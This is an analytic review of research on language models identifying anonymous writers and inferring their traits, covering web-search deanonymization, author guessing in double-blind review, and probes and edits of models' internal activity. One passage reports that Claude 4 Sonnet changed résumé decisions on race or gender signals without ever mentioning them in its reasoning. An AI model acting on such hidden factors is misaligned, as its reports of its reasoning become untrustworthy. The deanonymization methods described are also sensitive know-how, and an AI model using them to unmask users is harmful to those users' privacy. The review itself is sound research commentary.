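A model with web access doesn't need to have learned about a writer in advance to identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave models a summary of everything a user had posted, rather than a single text, and either a search engine or a large pool of candidates.

In one test, researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. Another model then searched the web for the person. It correctly named 226 of the 338, named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for most of the others. Its precision, the share of the names it gave that were right, was therefore about 90%. Its recall, the share of all users it correctly named, was 67%.

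In a second test, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. A program first found the accounts whose summaries were most similar to each profile, and models then compared the best candidates. When the researchers set the confidence threshold to give 99% precision, the method found 45.1% of the accounts. Similarity alone found 4.4%, and an older method that compared lists of facts such as employers and cities found 0.1%.

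Lermen and colleagues also divided individual Reddit users' histories into two parts and treated them as separate accounts. When the parts were a year apart and there were 10,000 candidates, the method matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. It matched only 2.8% at the same precision when it had just their opinions about films. At 90% precision, it matched 3% of users who had mentioned just one film in both parts and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

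These rates probably overstate the risk to a typical anonymous user, as the researchers acknowledge. People who link their forum account to LinkedIn have little reason to hide, so what they write may reveal more about them even with the links removed. Two halves of one account are also likely to be more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate.

The methods rely mainly on what people say about their lives, such as their jobs, places and interests, and much less on writing style. Lermen and colleagues say a skilled investigator would recognise the same signals. They argue that models threaten anonymity by making the work cheap, even if they don't exceed human ability. Each web search cost $1 to $4 and did in minutes what they say could take a person hours. They did not have investigators attempt the same cases, so their study doesn't show whether models or investigators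 would find more people.

The two studies also interpret the benefits of reasoning differently. Lermen and colleagues found that more reasoning raised recall, for example from 5.2% to 8.5% in the film test at 90% precision. They take this as some evidence that memorised data alone can't explain the results. Desai and colleagues think that reasoning helps a model retrieve what it has memorised. Both can be right because the tasks differ. A model given two profiles can use reasoning to compare them, while a model given one comment and no candidates must get the name from memory.

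### Whom to compare the models with

The study by Desai and colleagues has no human baseline, because no human readers tried to name the writers of its 18,677 texts. The human judgments in its appendices come from two people who checked whether a model had correctly compared other models' explanations of why a text looked human or AI-written.

Suitable human readers would be hard to find, because no one knows how 3,342 reviewers write. A typical machine-learning researcher might recognise a few close colleagues. Fable 5.2 would almost certainly beat any individual on the full set, but its advantage would again come from breadth of knowledge, as GPT-4's did in placing comments from many cities.

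A more informative test would ask people only about writers they know. Conference organisers could read reviews by people they have worked with for years, mixed with reviews by others, then name the writers they recognise and state their confidence. Regular users of the C++ forum could do the same with comments. If a model still did better on the same texts, its advantage would come from being better at recognising individual writers, not just from having data on more of them.

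Most existing figures on human readers concern the reverse problem, in which reviewers guess who wrote an anonymous paper. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* cites a study in which 62% of reviewers could not identify the authors. Fable 5.2 named a co-author for 46% of new papers, but the figures aren't comparable because the first counts reviewers rather than papers, and reviewers have no particular reason to work out who the authors are. A direct comparison needs people and models to attempt the same texts with the same candidates. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports such a comparison, in which researchers' first guesses were right 11% of the time and a model's were right 42% of the time.

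## Researchers and models matching abstracts to authors

*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* is one of the few studies that gave people and language models the same kind of identification task. Gloire and Mitra asked whether a reviewer who suspects a few people of writing an anonymous paper could use a model to choose among them. They report that the model was nearly four times as accurate as people. But the people did worse than random guessing, so that ratio is a poor guide to how the model compares with a competent reader.

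### The task and the scores

Twenty graduate researchers with several years' experience in machine learning or related fields each judged five machine-learning papers. For each paper, they saw the title, the abstract, and the names of the last-listed author and four other researchers who had written on similar topics. They gave each name a confidence score, which determined its rank.

Qwen2.5-72B, an openly available model from Alibaba, did the same kind of task on a corpus of more than 12,000 papers from many fields. Its first guess was right 42% of the time, compared with 11% for the participants. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 40%.

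Gloire and Mitra also report the mean reciprocal rank, which gives partial credit for near misses:

mean reciprocal rank = average of 1 / (true author's position in the ranking)

Each paper's score is 1 if the true author is ranked first, 0.5 if second and 0.2 if last of five. The participants scored 0.36 and Qwen scored 0.62.

### Worse than guessing

Someone who ranked the five names at random would put the true author first 20% of the time. Their mean reciprocal rank would be (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5, or about 0.46. The participants scored below both figures. If their 100 judgements were independent, random guessing would produce 11 or fewer correct answers only about 1% of the time.

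The bottom of the participants' rankings is even stranger. The table shows how often the true author came in each position, including a column with the participants' rankings reversed.

| True author's position | Random guessing | Participants | Participants, reversed | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 11% | 39% | 42% |
| Second | 20% | 12% | 20% | 19% |
| Third | 20% | 18% | 18% | 15% |
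| Fourth | 20% | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| Last | 20% | 39% | 11% | 12% |

Gloire and Mitra's participants ranked the true author last 39% of the time. Readers who saw no signs of authorship in an abstract would do so about 20% of the time, so something skewed the participants' rankings away from the true author. This conflicts with the paper's conclusion that such signs are "invisible to human judgment".

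Many of the researchers may have used the scale backwards, for example by entering 1 for the most likely author and 5 for the least likely. Reversing their rankings gives almost the same results as Qwen's, as would happen if they had used the scale backwards and were about as good as Qwen at the task. The match could also be a coincidence.

Tied scores could also produce too many last places. A participant who can't tell who wrote an abstract might give several names the same score, and a program might then rank the true author below all the others with that score.

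The distractors, which came from the author lists of related papers, may also have misled people. Some may have been better known for the topic than the true author, so a reader who chose the most familiar name would often be wrong. Gloire and Mitra don't report whether all twenty participants read the same five papers. If they did, a few misleading lists could explain the whole result, and the 1% calculation would not apply. Twenty readers who share the same mistaken hunches provide little more evidence than one reader, and one person guessing at random gets all five papers wrong about a third of the time.

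Misleading distractors would reveal a real weakness in human judgement, while a reversed scale would mean that people nearly matched the model. A mistake in the analysis is plausible, because the published results contain at least one other error. In one test, the average number of names needed to reach a given level of confidence falls from 2.78 to 2.00 as the required confidence rises from 60% to 70%, although raising the requirement should never lower the average.

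### The model's margin over chance

Qwen's lead over random guessing is more reliable than its lead over people because it doesn't depend on how the participants' answers were collected or scored. The 42% is based on about 12,000 papers, so its sampling error is less than one percentage point. Llama 3's score also barely changed when Gloire and Mitra shuffled the names again or asked for a ranking without confidence scores.

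Still, 20% is the right baseline only if the abstract is the model's only clue. The correct answer in the main test was always a paper's last author, who is often the head of a research group, while the distractors could come from anywhere in an author list. A model that picked the names it had seen most often might beat 20% without reading the abstract. Testing the model on the five names alone would have shown how much this affected the results.

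As a partial check, Gloire and Mitra repeated the task twice, first treating the co-author with the most publications as the correct answer, then the one with the fewest. They measured how often the true author was in the model's "suspect set", which starts with the name the model rated most likely and adds names until their combined confidence reaches 50%. The set contained the true author about 54% of the time for senior authors and 52% for junior ones. It held about two names on average, so a random set of that size would contain the author about 40% of the time.

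A preference for famous names should have lowered the model's accuracy on junior authors, so it can't be the whole explanation. But the model's training data can't have included much writing by some of these authors. The model may have identified them by elimination, which works only with a list of candidates. A model trained on the other four candidates' work can rule them out and pick the unfamiliar name.

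### Harder candidates

The choice of distractors affected the scores more than the choice of model did. In the easiest version, the distractors were random researchers, so a machine-learning paper might come with names from biology and economics. In the harder versions, they were researchers who worked on similar topics, found through Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex, two databases of scientific papers.

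| Distractors | Who guessed | First guess right | Author in suspect set | Random set of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random researchers | Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 84% | 36% |
| Similar topics (Semantic Scholar) | Qwen2.5-72B | 42% | 62% | 39% |
| Similar topics (Semantic Scholar) | Llama 3 70B | 40% | 58% | 37% |
| Similar topics (OpenAlex) | Llama 3 70B | 37% | 52% | 36% |
| Similar topics | Participants | 11% | 22% | 39% |

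Gloire and Mitra say scores fell from 84% to 62% to 52% because the candidates became increasingly similar, but the model also changed at the last step. Llama 3's own score fell only from 58% to 52% between the two databases.

Much of the success with random candidates came from matching a paper to a field. When all five candidates worked on similar topics, Qwen's first-guess accuracy fell from 49 points above chance to 22. Gloire and Mitra attribute the remaining lead to how researchers frame problems. In their example, two people both study classification, but one is interested in robustness and the other in efficiency. Those are still different subjects, though more narrowly defined. A harder test would use members of the same research group, who often share even these narrower subjects.

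Gloire and Mitra say they excluded clues from style, but they didn't rewrite the abstracts in neutral language. An abstract is usually in its authors' own words, so the study can't separate clues in the style from clues in the subject.

Accuracy fell to 35% when one model revised the other's ranking. The models also did poorly without a list, often giving incomplete answers or names from outside the dataset. Newer models can identify authors without a list, as Desai and colleagues found when they asked who wrote recent papers.

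### Were the conditions identical?

People and models received similar instructions but different kinds of papers, although Gloire and Mitra describe the conditions as "identical". The participants read only machine-learning papers, while Qwen's 42% covers many fields. Qwen did better in medicine, where its suspect set contained the author for 66% of papers, than in computer science, where it did so for 58%. It would therefore probably have scored somewhat below 42% on the papers the participants read.

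People and models also differed in what they knew about the candidates. A specialist in computer vision may never have heard of five people who work on speech recognition, and skill at reading abstracts wouldn't help. Gloire and Mitra didn't report which names the participants recognised, but they acknowledge that senior scholars who know a research community well might do better.

A model trained on the papers themselves would have had an unfair advantage. The papers appeared between January 2024 and October 2025, and Gloire and Mitra state that both models' training data ended in 2023. They removed papers that matched an earlier preprint, then searched the web for 200 of the remaining papers and found a pre-2023 version of only one.

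The 2023 date for Qwen is doubtful. Gloire and Mitra took it from a GitHub discussion, and *TiEBe* (2025), a test of how well models recall world events, also lists 2023 for this model but gives no month. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models about the news in *LLMLagBench* and found that stated dates can be wrong. Grok 4 gave its cutoff as November 2023 but answered well about events up to late 2024. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a smaller Qwen2.5 model the first 60% of each of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. It completed four word for word, but none from the 2025 competition, which suggests that its training data included text from 2024.

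Even so, memorisation probably explains little of the result. Llama 3 scored only two points below Qwen, and it can't have trained on papers that first appeared after Meta released it in April 2024.

The study doesn't show whether the ability came from prediction training, because it didn't compare base models with their post-trained versions. The task also doesn't require a general-purpose language model. A program described in 2003 matched 45% of a set of physics papers to their authors using only the papers' citations. Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2023) warned in *AI can crack double blind peer review* that programs able to recognise authors' styles could undermine anonymous review.

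### How often real reviewers know the author

Conferences and funding agencies have asked reviewers to identify who wrote anonymous work. These reviewers, usually specialists in the subject, provide a better human baseline. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2017) analysed 2,819 reviews from three computer science conferences. In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021), scientists reviewed applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) after staff had spent hours removing identifying details from each one.

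| Reviewers | Reviews | Reviews with a correct name | Accuracy when they guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASE 2016 (software engineering) | 1,029 | 9.8% | 72% |
| OOPSLA 2016 (programming) | 636 | 25.6% | 85% |
| PLDI 2016 (programming languages) | 1,154 | 19.1% | 74% |
| NIH grant applications | 3,580 | 21.6% | 78% |

The reviewers had no list of candidates and declined to guess in 70% to 86% of reviews. When they named someone, they were usually right. Reviewers who called themselves experts on a paper's topic guessed more often than others, but Le Goues and colleagues found that their guesses were no more accurate.

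Other studies give higher figures, though they are harder to compare. *The role of author identities in peer review* (Shah, 2023) reports that reviewers at a 2023 conference on theoretical computer science said they knew the authors in 110 of 451 reviews and had a reasonable guess in another 87. Nobody checked whether they were right. In an experiment published in 1991, referees at a leading economics journal correctly identified the authors for about 46% of anonymous papers. *Peer review practices by medical imaging journals* cites a survey in which reviewers for a neuroradiology journal were right in 90.3% of cases. That is close to the accuracy of conference reviewers who chose to guess, so the figure may leave out reviewers who had no idea.

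To compare these rates with the model's, suppose that a guesser knows the author of a share k of the papers and picks one of the five names at random for the rest. The guesser's accuracy is then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × 0.2

Qwen's 42% corresponds to a k of about 28%, and Llama 3's 37% with the hardest candidates corresponds to about 21%. Reviewers correctly named the author in 10% to 26% of the conference reviews and 22% of the grant reviews. On this rough scale, the models are about as accurate as a good reviewer or slightly more so, rather than four times as accurate.

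The reviewers had the advantage of reading the whole paper or application, and naming any one of a paper's authors counted as correct. Some had also seen the work before. At ASE, reviewers most often based their guesses on the paper's topic (75 responses), but they also used references to earlier work, data or code (31) and a draft, an earlier review or a talk (24). Shah also cites a study of two other conferences in which over a third of reviewers admitted searching for their assigned paper online.

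However, these reviewers did not have to guess. A reviewer who was 40% sure of a name might have left the question blank, whereas the model had to rank all five names every time and got credit whenever its top choice was right. Reviewers also had no list of names, which would have let them rule out people whose work they knew. Conference organisers could measure both effects by showing reviewers an abstract and five names before they open the paper, then giving a model the same abstracts and names.

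## Author traits decoded from a model's internal activity

A model's answers can understate what it has inferred about a writer, as Hu and colleagues found with film reviewers. Researchers can also look for a writer's traits in the numbers a model computes as it reads.

### What a probe measures

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, based on that token and the ones before it. In Llama-2-Chat 13B, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, each list has 5,120 numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a trait from such a list. The usual kind multiplies each number x by a weight w, adds up the results and turns the sum z into a probability:

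P(trait) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

To build a probe for age, researchers run texts by people of known ages through the model and adjust the probe's weights, not the model's, until the probabilities fit those ages. If the probe then accurately predicts the ages of new writers, the model's numbers contain information about age that a weighted sum can extract.

The model computes its internal numbers from the text, so they can't hold more information about the writer than the text does. The probe also learns from labelled examples, as the 2011 Twitter classifier did, and may find patterns that the model never uses. In Karvonen's chess experiment, for instance, a probe did better than chance even on a network with random weights.

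Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a "floor", the accuracy that a classifier gets from simple features of the text without using the model. The useful figure is how much of the remaining room for improvement the probe covers:

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best accuracy possible from the full text. If word counts alone reach 90% and the ceiling is 100%, a probe that scores 95% closes half of the gap between them. A probe that scores 90% gives no evidence that the model has inferred anything beyond what word counts provide.

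### A chat model's representation of its user

In the best-known study of this kind, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues looked for four user traits in the internal activity of Llama-2-Chat 13B. They had no suitable real conversations labelled with these traits, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to generate 13,900 conversations in which an invented user was meant to reflect a given trait. They then added the start of a sentence about the user's trait to each conversation and trained probes to predict the trait from the model's internal activity at that point.

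Garg later trained classifiers on the words, word pairs and short strings of characters in the same conversations.

| Trait | Groups | Most common group | Probe accuracy | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 25% | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | Male, female | 50% | 94% | 92% |
| Education | Some schooling, high school, college or beyond | 33% | 96% | 97% |
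| Economic status | Lower, middle, upper | 33% | 97% | 96% |

Allowing for the margin of error, the probes did no better than a classifier that used only the text's wording and not the model. This was true even at the best layers, although Chen and colleagues had taken the general rise in accuracy in later layers as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text.

Some of the clues seem to be patterns specific to the models that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the word-based classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to 88% on age, 90% on economic status and 76% on gender. GPT-4, which checked the conversations, couldn't reliably identify a user's education unless the chat stated it, yet word counts predicted it with 97% accuracy. Garg concludes that the probe scores neither establish nor rule out an internal representation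 of the user.

Chen and colleagues also tried the probes on 19 real people, who asked the chatbot for help with an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Guessing that everyone was a college-educated adult woman would have been right more often, about 86% of the time, assuming nobody was over 64. All 19 participants had a college degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women.

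Larger collections of real conversations also give much lower scores than the invented ones. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports results for probes on Gemma and Llama models, using two sets of chats by people who had described themselves. The probes usually beat simple baselines in some of the later layers, but their F1 reached only about 0.4 when they chose among all the groups in the data and about 0.7 when they chose between two groups of equal size.

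Models may not retain a trait even when the user states it outright. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), users gave their age group or gender at the start of a conversation. By the end, three models still gave the right age group the highest probability in about 90% of cases, but for gender the figure fell to 69% in Gemma.

### The ages of 300 invented authors

In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (November 2026), Fu, Liu and colleagues estimated authors' ages from the internal state of Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba. The model keeps part of its record of earlier text in a fixed-size memory of about 4.7 million numbers, which it updates with every token. They gave it the comments of all 300 authors in SynthPAI and read 8,192 randomly chosen numbers from this memory. They trained a predictor on four-fifths of the authors, tested it on the rest, and rotated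 the groups until they had an estimate for everyone.

The age estimates were off by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age of the training authors. They were within five years of the right age for 47.7% of authors, compared with 24.0% for the constant guess. The researchers also report better results than always guessing the most common group for sex, relationship status and education.

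The predictor's error on age is 42% smaller than the error from guessing the same age for everyone. In the 2016 study of real Twitter users, a single human reader's error was only 15% smaller, and the error of nine readers' average guess was 29% smaller. SynthPAI's authors are invented, and a real 50-year-old's writing may not show age in the same way, so these figures do not establish that a predictor using a fraction of a small model's memory is more accurate than nine people. Fu and colleagues also did not compare their predictor with one that used only the words of the comments, so it is unclear how much the model's processing added.

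Their second experiment gives some evidence that this information affects what a model does next. They used Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, which is divided into many small sub-networks and activates six per layer for each token. They had it read the same eight neutral tokens after different authors' comments, keeping everything but its fixed-size memory the same. The memory changed which sub-networks the model activated. From that pattern alone, the researchers estimated the ages of 60 authors with an average error of 7.56 years, against 11.33 for guessing the same age for everyone. The model needn't represent age itself for this to happen, since traces of a topic that older people discuss would have the same effect.

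### Changing the numbers to change the answer

A more direct way to test whether a model uses a trait is to alter its internal activity and see whether its output changes. Chen and colleagues did this by adding values to ten of the model's layers to shift its representation of the user towards a particular kind of person. For each trait, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, once for each of two contrasting users, such as an adolescent and an older adult. They then asked GPT-4 which answer was meant for which user.

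GPT-4 matched the answers correctly for all questions on age and education, 97% on economic status and 93% on gender, where guessing would score 50%. The content of the advice could also change. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's economic status to low, its answer was that there were no direct flights.

The probes that read traits most accurately were less effective at changing the model's answers. The successful changes used probes trained at the end of the user's own message, which were slightly less accurate (91% to 96%) than the probes in the table. Pushing the model along the more accurate probes' directions succeeded in only 80% to 93% of cases. High probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a model relies on the numbers the probe reads.

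A strong artificial push can also produce behaviour that wouldn't occur otherwise. The direction for low economic status may partly represent the topic of budget travel, regardless of who is asking. The sessions with real users provide some evidence that doesn't depend on a push. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the probe classified him as a woman, and the researchers saw several similar cases in which the probe was wrong about the user but matched the model's advice.

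Removing information avoids some of these problems, because a model that never used the information should behave much as before. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with models that decided whether to interview job applicants, giving them the same résumés with names that suggested different races and genders. Instructions against discrimination worked in simple tests, but when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

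To find a direction for race, they averaged a model's internal numbers over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and took the difference. They scaled it to get a direction u, and then moved every candidate to the midpoint b between the two groups along it:

new numbers = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v is the model's original list of numbers and v · u is its position along the direction. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender. In the four openly available models they edited, the differences in interview rates fell below 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in all of them. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, so the edit left most of the models' other abilities intact.

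The edit also worked when only a college hinted at race. The researchers removed the names from the résumés and added membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of this bias, even though the researchers had derived the direction from other texts that signalled race in other ways. One would expect this transfer if a model represents race itself, since there would be no reason for a table of word associations to link a first name with a college. Differences in the colleges' prestige and region alone wouldn't explain why an edit aimed at race reduced the bias.

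This is strong evidence that models use such representations, even when their answers don't reveal it. The researchers tested Claude 4 Sonnet without editing it, and it changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signals of race or gender changed, but never mentioned either in its reasoning. However, the traits were those of a job candidate and were signaled by names and colleges, so the study doesn't show that a model infers race or gender from writing style.

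### Base models and stages of training

Nearly all of these models had gone through post-training, so the results don't show whether training on prediction alone would have produced the same representations. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how a base model and its post-trained version represent a writer's age or sex, or tracked how those representations develop during a modern model's training.

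The closest evidence on real writers comes from an older paper, *SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022), which trained probes on models such as RoBERTa that had learned only to fill in missing words. The texts included product reviews by people who had given their age and gender, and social media posts by people of known gender. Gender probes on the largest version of RoBERTa reached an F1 of 0.81 on Facebook posts by public figures but only 0.57 on posts by members of the US Congress, who presumably write more formally.

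Lauscher and colleagues also compared versions trained on between 1 million and 30 billion words. The probes' average score rose at every step without levelling off, by about 13 points in total. Nearly 9 of those points came with the last step, from 1 billion words to 30 billion. Models need much less text to learn grammar, which fits the expectation that they learn about authors relatively late. However, the 30-billion-word version was also trained on a wider range of text, including news and web pages, which may account for some of the gain.

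Further training on other tasks partly overwrote the information about writers in the models' last layers, and post-training could do the same to a modern model.

Some character traits appear early in a modern training run. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) searched 17 saved versions of the base model OLMo-3-7B, from different points in its training, for directions in its internal activity that make its output more evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous. The first usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of training, although humour had barely emerged by the end. Directions from these early versions also worked on the post-trained model. That 0.22% is more than 10 billion tokens, so the result doesn't conflict with the slow learning that Lauscher and colleagues found.

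Prediction training alone can therefore produce lasting representations of character, and post-training adjusts how strongly they show. But the model displays these traits when it continues a story about a character whom the text describes, for example as harmful. It is much harder to work out a writer's age from a comment about traffic when the text doesn't describe the writer.

Base models also use traits that a text states. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on survey questions, giving both the same instructions and a description of the respondent. The two versions' answers differed from real people's by similar amounts, and the base model's answers varied more between demographic groups than real people's did. A base model has therefore learned how different kinds of author write, as the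 mixture formula requires, though it exaggerates the differences between groups. The experiment doesn't test whether the model can infer the group from the text.

Laubrock compared training stages most directly, using probes to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. The probes' success is weaker evidence than it looks, because classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well. On short chat messages, the word-based classifier had a d′ of 1.73, while the median for the probes was 1.35. In two Gemma models, a probe trained on newspaper articles even ranked chat messages in the wrong order, so these models had no single representation of AI authorship that applied to any text.

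In two models with published versions from each training stage, the decline in the answers on textbook summaries came with supervised fine-tuning, and later stages added little. Laubrock swapped internal activations between the base and fine-tuned versions. From the middle layers on, swapping the activations for the question after the text transferred the change, but swapping those for the text itself did not. Fine-tuning had mainly changed how the models used the information when they answered. If the same is true for age and sex, a base model would already hold most of what a chat model can tell about a writer, but nobody has tested this.

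Such a test is feasible because OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from throughout its training. Researchers could train age probes on each version, using texts by people who had reported their age, and subtract the accuracy achieved from word counts alone. They could then test whether the model uses age to predict text by neutralising the age direction, as Karvonen and Marks did for race, and measuring how much the log loss rises. This would be similar to but simpler than Gwern's proposal to measure the value of author inference in bits.
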